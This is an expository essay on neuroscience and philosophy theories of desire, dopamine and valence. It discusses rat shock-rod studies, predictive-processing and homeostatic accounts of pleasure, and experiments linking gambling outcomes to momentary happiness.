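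Each rat then spent up to 20 minutes a day in a chamber with a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, which gave a shock when touched. A laser stimulated the neurons whenever the rat came within about 2 cm of the rod, and stopped when the rat moved away. The rod took up only about 2 per cent of the floor, so the rat could easily avoid it.

Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding at it (a normal defence against threats) and then kept away. Over the first three days they averaged 1.75 shocks a session. Rats with light-sensitive neurons of all types averaged 13.9, and rats in which only D1 neurons were light-sensitive averaged 14.5. The experimenters removed any rat that reached 20 shocks, which may have lowered these averages. Many of the rats with light-sensitive neurons bit or chewed the rod, much as rats chew a lever that predicts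 sugar.

The experimenters next put an opaque barrier the size of a shoebox between the rats and the rod. In a single session, the first group climbed over it and got a shock an average of 12.4 times and the D1 group 9.9 times, compared with 1.4 times for control rats. The first two groups kept climbing over even though an experimenter lifted them back to the safe side after each shock.

On the fourth day of the original test, the laser stayed off but the rod still gave shocks. The average number of shocks fell to 3.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the D1 group. It rose again to 11.2 and 11.5 the next day, when the laser was back on. The attraction therefore depended mostly on what was happening in the rats' brains at the time. How quickly the rats began avoiding the rod also suggests they had already learned that it hurt.

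To test whether the rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser, Nguyen and Berridge let 35 of them turn it on for themselves, without any shocks, by poking their noses into a hole or touching a spout. Eleven didn't turn it on, even though they had gone to the shock rod.

| Average shocks per session, first three days | Rats that worked for the laser | Rats that didn't |
|---|---|---|
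| All neuron types | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| D1 neurons only | 17.1 | 13.8 |

The differences in the table aren't statistically significant, but only seven rats in the first group and four in the second didn't work for the laser, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in samples this small. In the D1 group, the rats that didn't work for the laser also crossed the barrier about half as often as the others (5.8 times versus 11.8), though this difference wasn't significant either. The laser may have had some appeal of its own, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because any rat could have had the laser without shocks by staying close to the rod and not touching it, and none did.

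Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the shocks added to the attraction. Their evidence is that the rats showed no special interest in a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks. They touched it no more than the controls did, and no more than when its laser was off. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the rats touched the dummy rod 18 to 20 times on average, more often than they touched the shock rod. They differed from the controls at the shock rod partly because the controls were avoiding it. The barrier test is better evidence of attraction, since a rat that had only lost its fear would have had no reason to keep climbing.

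Pain relief doesn't seem to explain the behaviour either, because the rats often flinched when they touched the rod. Nguyen and Berridge caution that it would be more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod, which had become an attractive cue, than that they wanted the shocks, which may have remained unpleasant. The rats were also drawn to a smell they had encountered under the rod, and spent more time in a chamber with that smell than in one that smelled of home.

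### Desire and predicted value

People usually want what they think they will like, and some theorists define desire as the prediction of gain. Berridge (2023) argues against this definition because, in the two experiments, salt-deprived rats want what they remember as disgusting, and rats with amygdala stimulation want what they have learned will hurt. Berridge concludes that desire has its own mechanisms, which evolved for useful goals but which predictions do not always control. In Kahneman's terms, an outcome's weight in a choice can be much greater than the pleasure the chooser predicts.

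The salt experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that desire can differ from remembered value, but the rats may have correctly predicted that salt would now taste good. Their "liking" faces suggest they did. The shock rod is a better case, because nothing about the rod had improved. But the argument still requires that what the rats wanted was the same thing they predicted would hurt, and Nguyen and Berridge's caution makes that less certain.

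Nguyen and Berridge also mention an experiment in which people said they would pay to avoid an electric shock. They then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do except press a button that shocked them. Several pressed it, one of them 190 times. A hedonist can say that boredom was worse than the shocks. An expectation theorist can say that people were curious, which might explain why they first pressed the button but hardly explains why one person kept pressing it.

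Predictions can still matter in ordinary desire. According to *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), people's nucleus accumbens responded more to food pictures that signalled real juice than to erotic or gruesome pictures that signalled nothing.

Berridge's argument is also aimed at forecasts of value, whereas the better version of the expectation account explains action by prior preferences. A salt-deprived rat can forecast a taste it has always hated and have a prior preference for it. The shock rod is harder to explain this way, because natural selection probably did not give rats a prior preference for electrified metal. An expectation theorist needs something else that the laser could have changed, and the usual candidate is precision.

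### Dopamine as precision

In their 2012 paper on dopamine, Friston and colleagues argue that it can't convey information about a reward, because it doesn't excite other neurons by itself and only changes how strongly they respond to other signals. They therefore propose that dopamine sets the precision of cues that lead to action. On this view, dopamine may signal "the value (precision) of prediction errors", whereas in rival theories it signals errors in predicting value.

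A simulated agent illustrates the idea. It reaches for targets in a familiar order until the order changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that its belief in the old order has a precision of 4 and the cues for the new one have a precision of 16. The cues get 16/20, or 80 per cent, of the weight, and the agent switches. If a loss of dopamine cuts the cues' precision to 1, they get only 20 per cent, and the agent keeps to the old order. In the simulations, lower precision delayed or prevented the switch, as happens to some people with Parkinson's disease.

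This theory explains some findings that don't fit well with the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Many dopamine neurons fire more in response to unpleasant events and their cues, when a reward prediction error should be negative. The theory also fits the rats without dopamine, which could still taste and enjoy sugar. It would say they didn't move because no cue had enough precision to make them. Friston and colleagues connect precision with incentive salience, and the two ideas are close, since both concern how strongly a cue can drive behaviour. However, their simulations cover only steady levels of dopamine, not the brief bursts that cues and rewards produce.

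Friston and his allies have made much larger claims. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, for example, has said that this kind of theory can "explain everything about the mind". Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, use dopamine as a test case. They describe three established hypotheses, each of which does something that the others don't:

- The anhedonia hypothesis connects disrupted dopamine with the loss of pleasure and motivation. Psychiatrists use the concept of anhedonia to diagnose depression and schizophrenia.
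- The incentive salience hypothesis explains how craving can grow without pleasure.
- The reward prediction error hypothesis gives precise equations for learning, and these fit the bursts of many dopamine neurons.

To replace these hypotheses, a free energy theorist would have to derive a version of each from the free energy principle and show that it explains what the original explains. Colombo and Wright say that nobody had done this. Friston and colleagues had said that their account "connects" to the other ideas, which is weaker than deriving them. Colombo and Wright conclude that science needs several theories of dopamine and that claims to have unified them are unwarranted.

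They are right about the missing derivations, but the case for needing several theories is weaker. The three hypotheses partly contradict each other. Berridge denies that dopamine causes pleasure or teaches animals about reward. Researchers may therefore be using all three because they don't yet know which is correct. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff report that researchers are divided over whether models based on the free energy principle describe real systems or are only useful tools for making predictions. If they are only tools, "dopamine is precision" doesn't compete with other claims about what dopamine does.

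### Prediction or hindsight

Even a theory used only as a tool for prediction has to make its predictions in advance, and an expectation theorist could have predicted part of the salt experiment's result. Physiologists already knew that the body regulates sodium, and anyone who turned that knowledge into a prior preference would have expected salt to become attractive as soon as sodium ran low. But they wouldn't have expected the rats to nibble a lever that had never helped them get salt. To explain that, they would have to add that a need for sodium raises the precision of cues for salt, which would borrow the main idea of incentive salience.

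The theory explains the shock rod result only in hindsight. Precision strengthens whatever response a cue already produces, and rats usually bury this rod or keep away from it. The natural prediction before the experiment would therefore have been that the laser would make them more afraid. In an earlier study, pairing the same kind of stimulation with a cue for unavoidable shocks did make rats freeze and avoid more. A precision theorist can still say that the laser gave the rod so much precision as a cue for action that the rats couldn't leave it alone. But because the theory can explain both results by saying that precision went up, it didn't predict either of them.

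Incentive salience theorists have a similar but smaller problem. They call the rod's attraction a paradox, and they explained it only after the first results, by proposing that shocks and rewards may activate overlapping circuits. But treating the rod as a "wanted" cue suggested further tests, including whether rats would climb a barrier to reach it and seek out its smell. Friston and colleagues have proposed a comparable test of their own theory. If dopamine sets precision, drugs that alter dopamine should change how quickly people learn from their errors, and researchers can estimate that rate from people's choices. They could then use an estimate from one task to set the precision in another before seeing how the subjects behave.

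## Theories of pleasure as a change in prediction error

Even if dopamine sets precision, that doesn't explain why sugar tastes good to a rat with almost no dopamine. Several theorists have tried to explain pleasure itself in terms of expectation. Most of them say that a creature feels good when the mismatch between its expectations and its senses is shrinking, and bad when the mismatch is growing. If pleasure depended only on how much a creature expected a state, routine activities such as brushing one's teeth would be among the most pleasant of the day.

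### Pleasure as falling free energy

Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli gave this idea a mathematical form in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*. They define valence as −F′(t), the negative of free energy's rate of change. Falling free energy is pleasant and rising free energy is unpleasant. Constant free energy is neutral, whether it is high or low.

Suppose a man comes in from the snow and sits down by a fire. The table gives invented figures for his free energy, in nats, on the assumption that it equals his surprisal.

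| Minute | Free energy | Value (minus surprisal) | Valence (fall since the last minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 | |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The man feels best in the first minute, while he is still cold, and feels neither good nor bad once he has been warm for a while. But being warm has the lowest surprisal in the series, so on Friston's definition it is the most valuable state. Joffily and Coricelli themselves distinguish value, which depends on the level of free energy, from pleasure, which depends on how fast that level is falling. The most expected state therefore isn't the most pleasant one, and nobody who accepts both definitions can equate a state's value with the pleasure of being in it.

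The definition also implies that pleasure and displeasure cancel out exactly over any day that ends with free energy where it began. Each minute's valence is the drop in free energy during that minute, so the man's total is 4 nats however quickly he warms up. If he goes back into the snow until his free energy is 5 again, he undergoes 4 nats of displeasure. Exact cancellation is hard to believe of a day with a migraine, or of a day at a friend's wedding. A defender could say that felt intensity isn't proportional to the rate of change in free energy, but would then need another principle to relate the two.

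Joffily and Coricelli define several emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. In his second minute by the fire, the man counts as happy, because his free energy is still falling but more slowly. If it had fallen from 5 to 4 to 2, he would have counted as hopeful. He would count as fearful if it rose faster and faster, and as unhappy if it rose more and more slowly. Relief and disappointment occur at the turning points. The definitions leave out uncertainty, which philosophers usually build into hope and fear, but in simulations the agent was more uncertain on average after hope or fear than after happiness or unhappiness. The definitions still seem too narrow, since a student can hope for a good exam result all week while nothing changes.

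The simulations also show how displeasure could be useful as a sign that the world has changed. An agent plays a slot machine and estimates the probability that it pays out a dollar. The true probability is 0.5 for the first 100 plays, then switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 plays. An agent without valence settles on 0.5 and misses the switches. An agent with valence gives more weight to recent plays when its free energy rises, so it follows the switches quickly.

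But this agent has no preference for winning. After a long losing streak, an unexpected dollar raises its free energy, so the win counts as unpleasant, whereas a real gambler would be delighted. Joffily and Coricelli answer that people have expectations at several levels. When an old friend from far away turns up at the door, the visit violates an expectation about where the friend is but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. Someone about to be hit by a bicycle correctly predicts its path, but the collision would violate their more abstract expectation of walking down the street unharmed.

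This answer works only if the abstract expectations are prior preferences, since a lonely person may predict that they will see nobody. It also lets a theorist explain almost any feeling by choosing whichever level fits after the fact. Joffily and Coricelli say that researchers should test the theory against a particular generative model, which would prevent this. But so far they offer only an intuition about which levels matter most for feeling.

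### Progress compared with expected progress

People reduce prediction errors whenever they walk down a street, but they rarely feel much about it. To explain this, Van de Cruys's *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* borrows an idea from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who proposed that emotion depends on whether people approach their goals faster or slower than they expected. *Losing Ourselves* treats this comparison between actual and expected progress as a creature's check on how well its model for action is performing.

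Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, give the example of someone on crutches with a broken leg. The person still gets around, but more slowly than they expect, which is frustrating. Someone who finds a conversation in a second language surprisingly easy has the opposite experience.

On this version, valence is the actual fall in free energy minus the expected fall. Suppose the man by the fire expects his free energy to fall by 1.5 nats a minute. In the first minute it falls by 2 nats, so his valence is 0.5. In the second it falls by only 1, so his valence is −0.5 and he becomes impatient even though he is still warming up. If he goes on expecting the same progress once he is warm and his free energy has stopped falling, his valence is −1.5 each minute. Van de Cruys uses this kind of result against the dark room objection, since no unchanging situation can satisfy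 a creature that expects to keep making progress.

This version works best for pleasures that meet no obvious bodily need. Kiverstein and colleagues use it to explain why novelty can feel good. Travellers in a strange city make many prediction errors but may resolve them faster than they expect. Van de Cruys explains laughter similarly. A joke quickly builds up a mismatch that the listener doesn't expect to resolve, and the punchline resolves it all at once. Babies love peek-a-boo until they have fully learned that a hidden face is still there, because after that they have no more errors to reduce.

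But expected rates change with experience. After a few weeks, the person on crutches expects to move slowly and finds it less frustrating. If people's expectations became accurate, their feelings would average out to neutral however well or badly they were doing. Van de Cruys accepts that emotions fade in this way, and adds that people who expect too much progress will feel bad most of the time even when they progress quickly. That seems true of some perfectionists.

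Van de Cruys distinguishes the level of error, its rate of change, and the deviation of that rate from the expected rate. The rate may set a continuous background tone, while deviations produce more intense emotions. In his second minute, the man would have a pleasant background feeling mixed with impatience. People have such mixed feelings, but a theory with two sources of valence is harder to test unless someone specifies how they combine.

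### Confidence and uncertainty

A hiker lost in fog feels better when she sees a signpost, even though she is just as cold and hungry. In 2021, Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed a theory that fits this case well. As Krupnik describes it, valence reflects changes in a creature's confidence in its policies, which is higher when those policies have lower expected free energy on average.

Suppose the hiker is choosing between two paths with expected free energies of 1 and 2 nats. In a standard version of active inference, the probability of taking a path is proportional to exp(−γG), where G is the path's expected free energy and γ is the precision of her policies. If γ is 1, she takes the better path with probability 0.73. If the signpost raises γ to 3, the probability rises to 0.95. The increase in γ feels good, but a steady γ of 3 feels neutral.

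"Confidence" can mean being sure what to do or being sure that things will go well. A patient torn between two treatments who learns that one can't work is surer what to do, but the news is bad. Krupnik's description handles this case correctly because losing a good option raises the average expected free energy. It is less helpful for explaining pleasures that involve no plan, such as smelling bread through an open door. Researchers have simulated the process, but *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes that it is unclear what neural mechanism could carry it out.

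The neuropsychologist Mark Solms ties feeling more closely to the body, arguing that affect is an extended form of homeostasis, the process that keeps the body within healthy limits (Solms, 2019). He argues that in situations people haven't predicted, they feel decreases in expected uncertainty as pleasure and increases as displeasure. The body can adjust its blood pressure without feeling, but someone who is both thirsty and exhausted has to decide whether to look for water or sleep. According to Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*, Solms identifies consciousness with felt uncertainty about how to rank such competing needs.

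Solms places the mechanism in the upper brainstem. His evidence includes children born without most of their cerebral cortex, and patients whose tiny brainstem injuries put them in a coma. The coma cases show that the brainstem is necessary for feeling, but they don't show that feeling consists in uncertainty, because the injuries could end feeling by damaging something else it depends on. Feelings can also be intense when there is little uncertainty about priorities, as when someone's hand is on a hot stove.

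### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe a similar theory that doesn't need surprisal. They treat an animal's bodily condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates, such as water or temperature. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, the animal's drive is its distance from a set point in this space. Reward is a reduction in that distance.

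Suppose an animal is 3 units too cold and 4 units short of water. Measured in a straight line, its distance from the set point is √(9 + 16), or 5. A drink that makes up the shortage reduces the distance to 3, so the reward is 2. For an equally thirsty animal at the right temperature, the same drink reduces the distance from 4 to 0, so the reward is 4. If that animal keeps drinking, it moves past the set point and the reward becomes negative. This fits Cabanac's finding that the same flavour pleases hungry people and can disgust full ones.

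Keramati and Gutkin prove that, in their framework, seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. An animal can't gain extra reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking. If it becomes 4 units short of water, it loses 4 units of reward, and drinking later gains it only 4. If delay multiplies the later reward by 0.9, the drink is worth only 3.6, for a net loss of 0.4.

Keramati and Gutkin treat a decrease in distance from the set point as an improvement, as Joffily and Coricelli treat a decrease in free energy. If the prior preference falls off steadily with distance from the set point, the same changes count as improvements in both theories. But Keramati and Gutkin's claim is about reward, which need not be pleasant, so they can explain why an animal learns to drink without saying that drinking feels good. Researchers can also measure some set points independently, which is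 harder to do for a person's abstract expectations. However, people have no set point for jokes, so the theory needs an addition to explain why people seek out jokes.

### Responsiveness instead of prediction

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) also treats valence as a rate but does not use a generative model. It starts from how responsive a system is, as described by a Jacobian, which is a table of sensitivities. Each entry measures how much one of the system's actions would change if one of its parameters, such as the strength of a connection between neurons, changed slightly. Actions here include the firing of neurons as well as movements.

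The scale of the table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the entries are 3 and 4, the scale is 5. If both entries halve, the scale is 2.5 and its natural logarithm falls by 0.69. If nothing the system does responds to anything, the scale is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. This state roughly corresponds to death. Valence is the rate at which the system's internal signals change this logarithm. These include signals from pain receptors, hunger signals and forecasts of the body's energy.

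The logarithm helps explain why food is more pleasant to a hungry creature. In Balduzzi's model of a body, the energy signal multiplies all activity by E / (E + E₀), where E is the energy reserve. If E₀ is 1, a meal that raises the reserve from 0.5 to 1.5 raises this factor from 0.33 to 0.60, which increases its logarithm by 0.59. If the reserve starts at 4, the same meal increases the logarithm by only 0.04.

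Only changes carried by internal signals count towards valence. A stroke can destroy a large area of cortex painlessly, because brain tissue has no pain receptors. General anaesthesia reduces responsiveness faster than almost anything else, yet patients don't find it horrible, because the drug bypasses these signals. When Balduzzi blocked the energy signal in the model, the reserve ran down as before but valence stayed at zero. Similarly, some people with long-standing diabetes lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar.

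Balduzzi also simulated an injury to one of 32 parts of a body. Without receptors, the body lost more tissue but had no negative valence, like people born unable to feel pain. When the receptors fired without an injury, valence was negative, as in phantom limb pain. But these results follow from the definitions and from settings that Balduzzi chose by hand, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. Unfelt damage also doesn't decisively favor Balduzzi's theory over Joffily and Coricelli's, because free energy depends on what a creature senses and believes, so damage that the creature can't sense need not raise free energy.

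In a more informative simulation, the body learned how strongly its receptors should affect its activity. When it learned to protect its energy and tissue, it rested when injured, and more harmful injuries hurt more. When it learned to maximise its own responsiveness instead, it became more active after an injury. The injury felt good at first, but then the body's energy collapsed.

Balduzzi concludes that language models have no valence because they don't sustain themselves. Power cuts and physical damage can stop a language model, but nothing it does affects its power supply, and it has no internal signal of that supply or of damage. Balduzzi doesn't count training as felt, because people impose its goal from outside. An ordinary robot that recharges its own battery isn't self-sustaining either, since it works at full strength until the battery cuts out. It would qualify if it had learned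 to recharge and a signal of its charge gradually reduced its responsiveness. It would then have valence if it were also a single subject of experience.

This conclusion follows from Balduzzi's hypothesis that only self-sustaining subjects have valence. Its main support is that the creatures people think have feelings are self-sustaining, and that their emotional circuits developed from bodily regulation. But those creatures have much else in common, including nervous systems and an evolutionary history, so the evidence doesn't show that valence depends on self-maintenance. It also seems odd that the way a battery runs down could determine whether a robot can suffer.

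### Steady contentment

After dinner, a woman sits on her porch for an hour and feels content. Her free energy is low and steady, her plans aren't changing, her bodily needs are met and her responsiveness is constant. If the rate theories are right, she should feel neutral. Balduzzi says explicitly that valence is close to zero in any steady system.

A rate theorist could reply that she really is neutral and that "contentment" only means having no complaints. Van de Cruys points out that habits usually bring no great pleasure, which suggests that much of a steady life is neutral. But people can tell contentment from indifference, and they prefer contentment.

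Van de Cruys suggests that steady progress can produce a diffuse sense of well-being, like the absorption people call flow. That may be right for a musician in the middle of a difficult piece, but the woman on her porch isn't making progress at anything. Even if she has many tiny needs that arise and are met, so that her free energy goes from 1 to 1.2 and back, each small pleasure follows an equal displeasure, and the total is still zero.

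Comparing the actual rate of change with the expected rate gives a better reply. If she expects her free energy to rise by 0.1 nats a minute and it stays constant, every minute scores 0.1. But to stay content for the hour, she has to keep expecting a rise that never comes. This might describe someone who has recently recovered from an illness, but it would be a strange account of contentment in general.

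Joffily and Coricelli include mood in their model as a separate number that stays constant while free energy changes. A good mood makes the agent trust its past experience more. The model can therefore account for lasting contentment, but only by adding a pleasant state that isn't a rate of change of free energy.

Van de Cruys mentions a person who felt intense bliss during epileptic seizures, when everything seemed certain and the experience was like a continuous series of "a-ha" moments. He takes this as support for his view that bliss involves certainty and needs no particular object. But the person's description fits a level theory about as well as a rate theory, because it includes both lasting certainty, which is a low level of prediction error, and a series of discoveries, which continually reduces that error.

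### Pain that stays the same

The woman whose back has hurt for twenty years presents the opposite problem. Suppose it now hurts equally all day, and she predicts this perfectly. Her pain isn't neutral, even though the rate of change of its surprisal is zero, whether that surprisal is 3 nats under her prior preference or almost zero under her forecast. She also expects this rate of change, her confidence in her plans is steady, and she has little uncertainty about what the next hour will be like.

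Van de Cruys says that pain never becomes an expected state, however well a person predicts it, because tissue damage violates the body's expectation of being intact. That would explain why she still wants a cure. It doesn't explain why the pain feels bad, because it concerns the level of error, and the theory ties feelings to the rate at which error changes. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also explains why she wants relief but not why the pain feels bad. Her distance from the set point remains large, so reducing it would be rewarding, but a constant distance gives no negative reward.

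Balduzzi addresses the problem most directly, and says that pain that persists while its signals stay constant would count against the theory. Weak lasting pain tends to fade, while stronger lasting pain often intensifies as the nervous system becomes more sensitive. On this view, pain that seems constant involves signals that are still changing.

That may be true for a while, but the numbers become implausible over long periods. If valence is only −0.01 a minute, the signals have to lower the logarithm of responsiveness by 14.4 in a day, which would reduce responsiveness to less than a millionth of its starting value. Balduzzi allows unfelt changes to offset the loss, so the woman needn't become unresponsive. But the pain signals would still have to keep strengthening, and no receptor or nerve can do that without limit. If they rose and fell instead, she should feel relief about half the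 time.

The obvious repair is to make valence depend on the level of free energy as well as its rate of change. Contentment could then be pleasant because free energy is low, and constant pain unpleasant because it is high, while the man by the fire would still enjoy warming up. But the theorist would have to say which level is neutral and how much the level counts relative to the rate of change. The most expected state might also be pleasant, which would undo the theory's separation of pleasure from value.

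### Why it should feel like anything

As a heated room warms up, the gap between its temperature and the thermostat's setting shrinks, but few people think the thermostat feels relief. Joffily and Coricelli say their slot-machine agent can "experience basic forms of emotion". The agent is a short program that updates a few numbers after each play, and the simulation gives no reason to think it feels bad when one of those numbers rises.

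Stänicke, Hovet and Stänicke (2026), in *Freud's Model of the Mind Within a Predictive Processing Neuroscientific Paradigm*, say that pleasure and pain feel like something to make people update their models or act. But the slot-machine agent also updates its model in response to its valence signal, and a signal can have that effect without being felt. *Consciousness in active inference* argues that experience depends on a creature estimating how reliable its own model for action is. On this account, sensations mean something to the creature because they bear on whether it can keep itself going. This explains why a sensation should matter to the creature's choices, but it's less clear why the sensation should feel like anything.

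Friston has co-written papers that differ on how much the theory can explain. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) claims to give sufficient conditions for saying that something has feelings. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) says that active inference is not in itself a theory of consciousness, and sets aside the question of how consciousness arises. The second position is easier to defend, since the equations describe how a system processes information and nobody has derived a feeling from them. Balduzzi doesn't derive one either, and takes the hypothesis that Jacobians shape experience from an earlier paper.

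A defender could say that no derivation is needed because valence simply is the rate of change. Van de Cruys says that valence "is those dynamics" of error, rather than something added to them. Solms similarly regards the mental and the physical as two aspects of the same thing. Scientists accept that water is H₂O without asking for a further explanation. But they would give up that identity if they found water that contained no H₂O, and the woman on her porch seems to feel pleasure without any fall in free energy.

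## Experiments on expectation and how people feel

Several psychologists have asked people how happy they are while they gamble for small sums. Gambling lets the researchers control how much money people expect and how much they get, which is easier than controlling how content someone feels.

### Better than expected

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. For example, they could take nothing or risk losing 36p to win 65p. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

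Their happiness depended mostly on recent trials, in a way that this equation describes:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each sum covers every trial j so far. CR is the sure reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble (its average payout), if the person chose to gamble. RPE is the reward prediction error, here the actual payout minus EV. The w's are weights, and γ is a forgetting factor that makes recent trials count more. On average γ was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8 per cent (0.61⁵) of the effect of £1 won just now.

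Suppose a woman gambles on winning £3 or nothing. Each pound of expected value adds 4 points to her happiness, and each pound of reward prediction error adds 8. These weights are invented, but Rutledge and colleagues found that prediction errors had the larger weight. If her chance of winning is 20 per cent, the expected value is 60p, and a win exceeds it by £2.40, which is the prediction error. Winning therefore adds 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 2.4, or 21.6 points.

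| Chance of winning £3 | Effect of winning | Effect of not winning | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | +21.6 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| 80 per cent | +14.4 | −9.6 | +9.6 |

Better odds make a win less delightful and a failure more disappointing, but they make her happier on average because she wins more often.

Surprisal based on the forecast can't explain this pattern. In the real experiment the odds were always even, so every outcome of a gamble had a surprisal of 0.69 nats. Yet winning nothing made people happier if they could have lost £2, and less happy if they could have won £2. A reward prediction error can distinguish these cases because it is positive when an outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse.

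Expectations also affected happiness before people learned the result. In a version with 21 people, the experimenters hid the results of half the gambles. People were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value, even if they never learned how it turned out. The main findings also held for 18,420 people who played on their phones for points, without pay. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error* reports that a similar equation, with an added term for gradual drift, explained 47 to 69 per cent of the variation in mood in four more datasets, one of them from a clinic.

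### The chance of winning and the size of the prize

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked whether people respond to errors in predicting how much they will win or whether they will win at all. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but they had to learn from experience how often it won. The better car won 80 per cent of the time in both tasks, but it was always the same car in the stable task, while the cars swapped roles every 20 races in the volatile task. The prizes varied at random, so they did not help people predict which car would win.

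Suppose a man thinks his car has a 0.7 chance of winning, and it wins. His probability prediction error is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3, whether the prize is 10 points or 50. His reward prediction error is 10 − 7, or 3 points, for the small prize and 50 − 35, or 15 points, for the large one. Probability prediction errors explained happiness better. Together with the estimated chance of winning, they explained 58 per cent of the variation in happiness in the stable task and 62 per cent in the volatile one. When Blain and Rutledge used reward prediction errors instead, these figures fell to 47 and 51 per cent.

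This is encouraging for an expectation theorist, because people's happiness followed the errors that helped them learn how the cars behaved, not the size of the prizes, from which they learned nothing. But a hedonist can point out that people were much happier after a win than after a loss (63.8 against 34.5 in the stable task). People learn as much from an unexpected loss as from an equally unexpected win, but they don't enjoy the loss.

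Rearranging Blain and Rutledge's equation shows that, in the stable task, a win in the latest race raised happiness by 1.32 standard deviations of a person's ratings. For a given result, raising the estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered happiness by only 0.23 standard deviations. A model that counted wins and losses but ignored expectations did about as well overall as one that included them. Winning is a reward however much it pays, so the paper's title contrasts learning with reward too strongly.

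People were also happier on average in the stable task (55.0 against 49.5), partly because they won more often. They picked the better car in 81 per cent of stable races and 63 per cent of volatile ones, so they should have won about 68 and 58 per cent of their bets. People rated their happiness about 29 points higher after a win than after a loss, so the extra wins account for roughly 3 points of the 5.5-point gap. Blain and Rutledge likewise suspect that poorer choices explain part of the difference. Happiness was also a point or two lower after both wins and losses in the volatile task, which might reflect a dislike of unpredictability.

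People's learning rate roughly tripled in the volatile task, from 0.16 to 0.47, as they gave more weight to the latest race. But their happiness still depended on the last six or seven races, as it had in the stable task. If happiness simply followed learning, the number of races it depended on should have changed too.

Blain and Rutledge suggest that the size of a prize affects happiness only when people need to learn about it. That doesn't explain the earlier gambling task, where the amounts affected happiness even though people had nothing to learn. Perhaps winning a race felt like an achievement, whatever the prize.

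### Reward, expectation and regret

Someone who wins $1 may be pleased because a dollar is worth having, because they expected less, or because they would have lost money by choosing differently. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, call these explanations the reward, prediction error and counterfactual comparison theories. (This is Daniel Parr, not the Thomas Parr who writes about active inference.)

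All three theories predict that people feel better when they get more, so that finding can't distinguish between them. Their other predictions differ. If only prediction errors matter, expecting an extra dollar should make people feel worse by as much as receiving one makes them feel better. If only counterfactual comparisons matter, the same should be true of an extra dollar that the rejected option would have paid. If only reward matters, neither the expected dollar nor the forgone one should make a difference.

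Parr and colleagues therefore estimated each effect separately and looked for the mixture of theories that best reproduced the estimates. Suppose people's ratings rise by 6 points for each dollar received, fall by 2 for each dollar expected, and fall by 1 for each dollar the other option paid.

| Theory | $1 received | $1 expected | $1 from the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +2 | −2 | 0 |
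| Counterfactual comparison | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +6 | −2 | −1 |

Prediction errors and counterfactual comparisons together explain only 3 of the 6 points for receiving a dollar, so reward must explain the rest. The absolute sizes of the effects add up to 9 points, of which prediction error accounts for 4, reward for 3 and counterfactual comparison for 2. If receiving a dollar had raised ratings by only 3 points, the reward theory would have been unnecessary. The real analysis used seven effects, including some on how people felt after choosing but before they saw the result.

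In the first experiment, 79 students chose between pairs of abstract images that paid anything from −$5 to $5. They saw what both images paid and regularly rated how they felt in general. In another experiment, 120 people recruited online won or lost $2 on each choice, and the odds slowly changed. They rated how the image they had chosen, or its result, made them feel. The figures below are the estimated shares of the effects that each theory explained, which needn't add up to 1.

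| Theory | General feelings (students) | Feelings about the choice or result (online group) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual comparison | 0.24 | 0.09 |

In both experiments, the probability that all three theories were needed was over 99 per cent, but their relative importance differed greatly. The first experiment alone would suggest that feelings depend mainly on expectations, while the second would suggest that expectations hardly matter. Parr and colleagues had predicted a shift towards reward, because asking people about a result directs their attention to it. But the two experiments also differed in their prizes and odds, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole shift.

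### Choosing what felt better

Parr and colleagues then used the same experiments to ask whether feelings affect later choices. For each image, they calculated one running average of the money it had paid and another of how people had felt about its results. Both averages helped predict what people chose next. However, the estimated feelings depended largely on the money, so the second average might have helped only by correcting mistakes in the first.

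They designed a third experiment, with 323 students, to rule this out. At the start of each trial, a box on the screen showed either a gain or a loss of $2. The student then chose between two images. Half the time the student received the amount in the box, whichever image they had chosen. Otherwise they lost 5 cents, got nothing or gained 5 cents, depending on the image. The students did not know that every image had the same odds.

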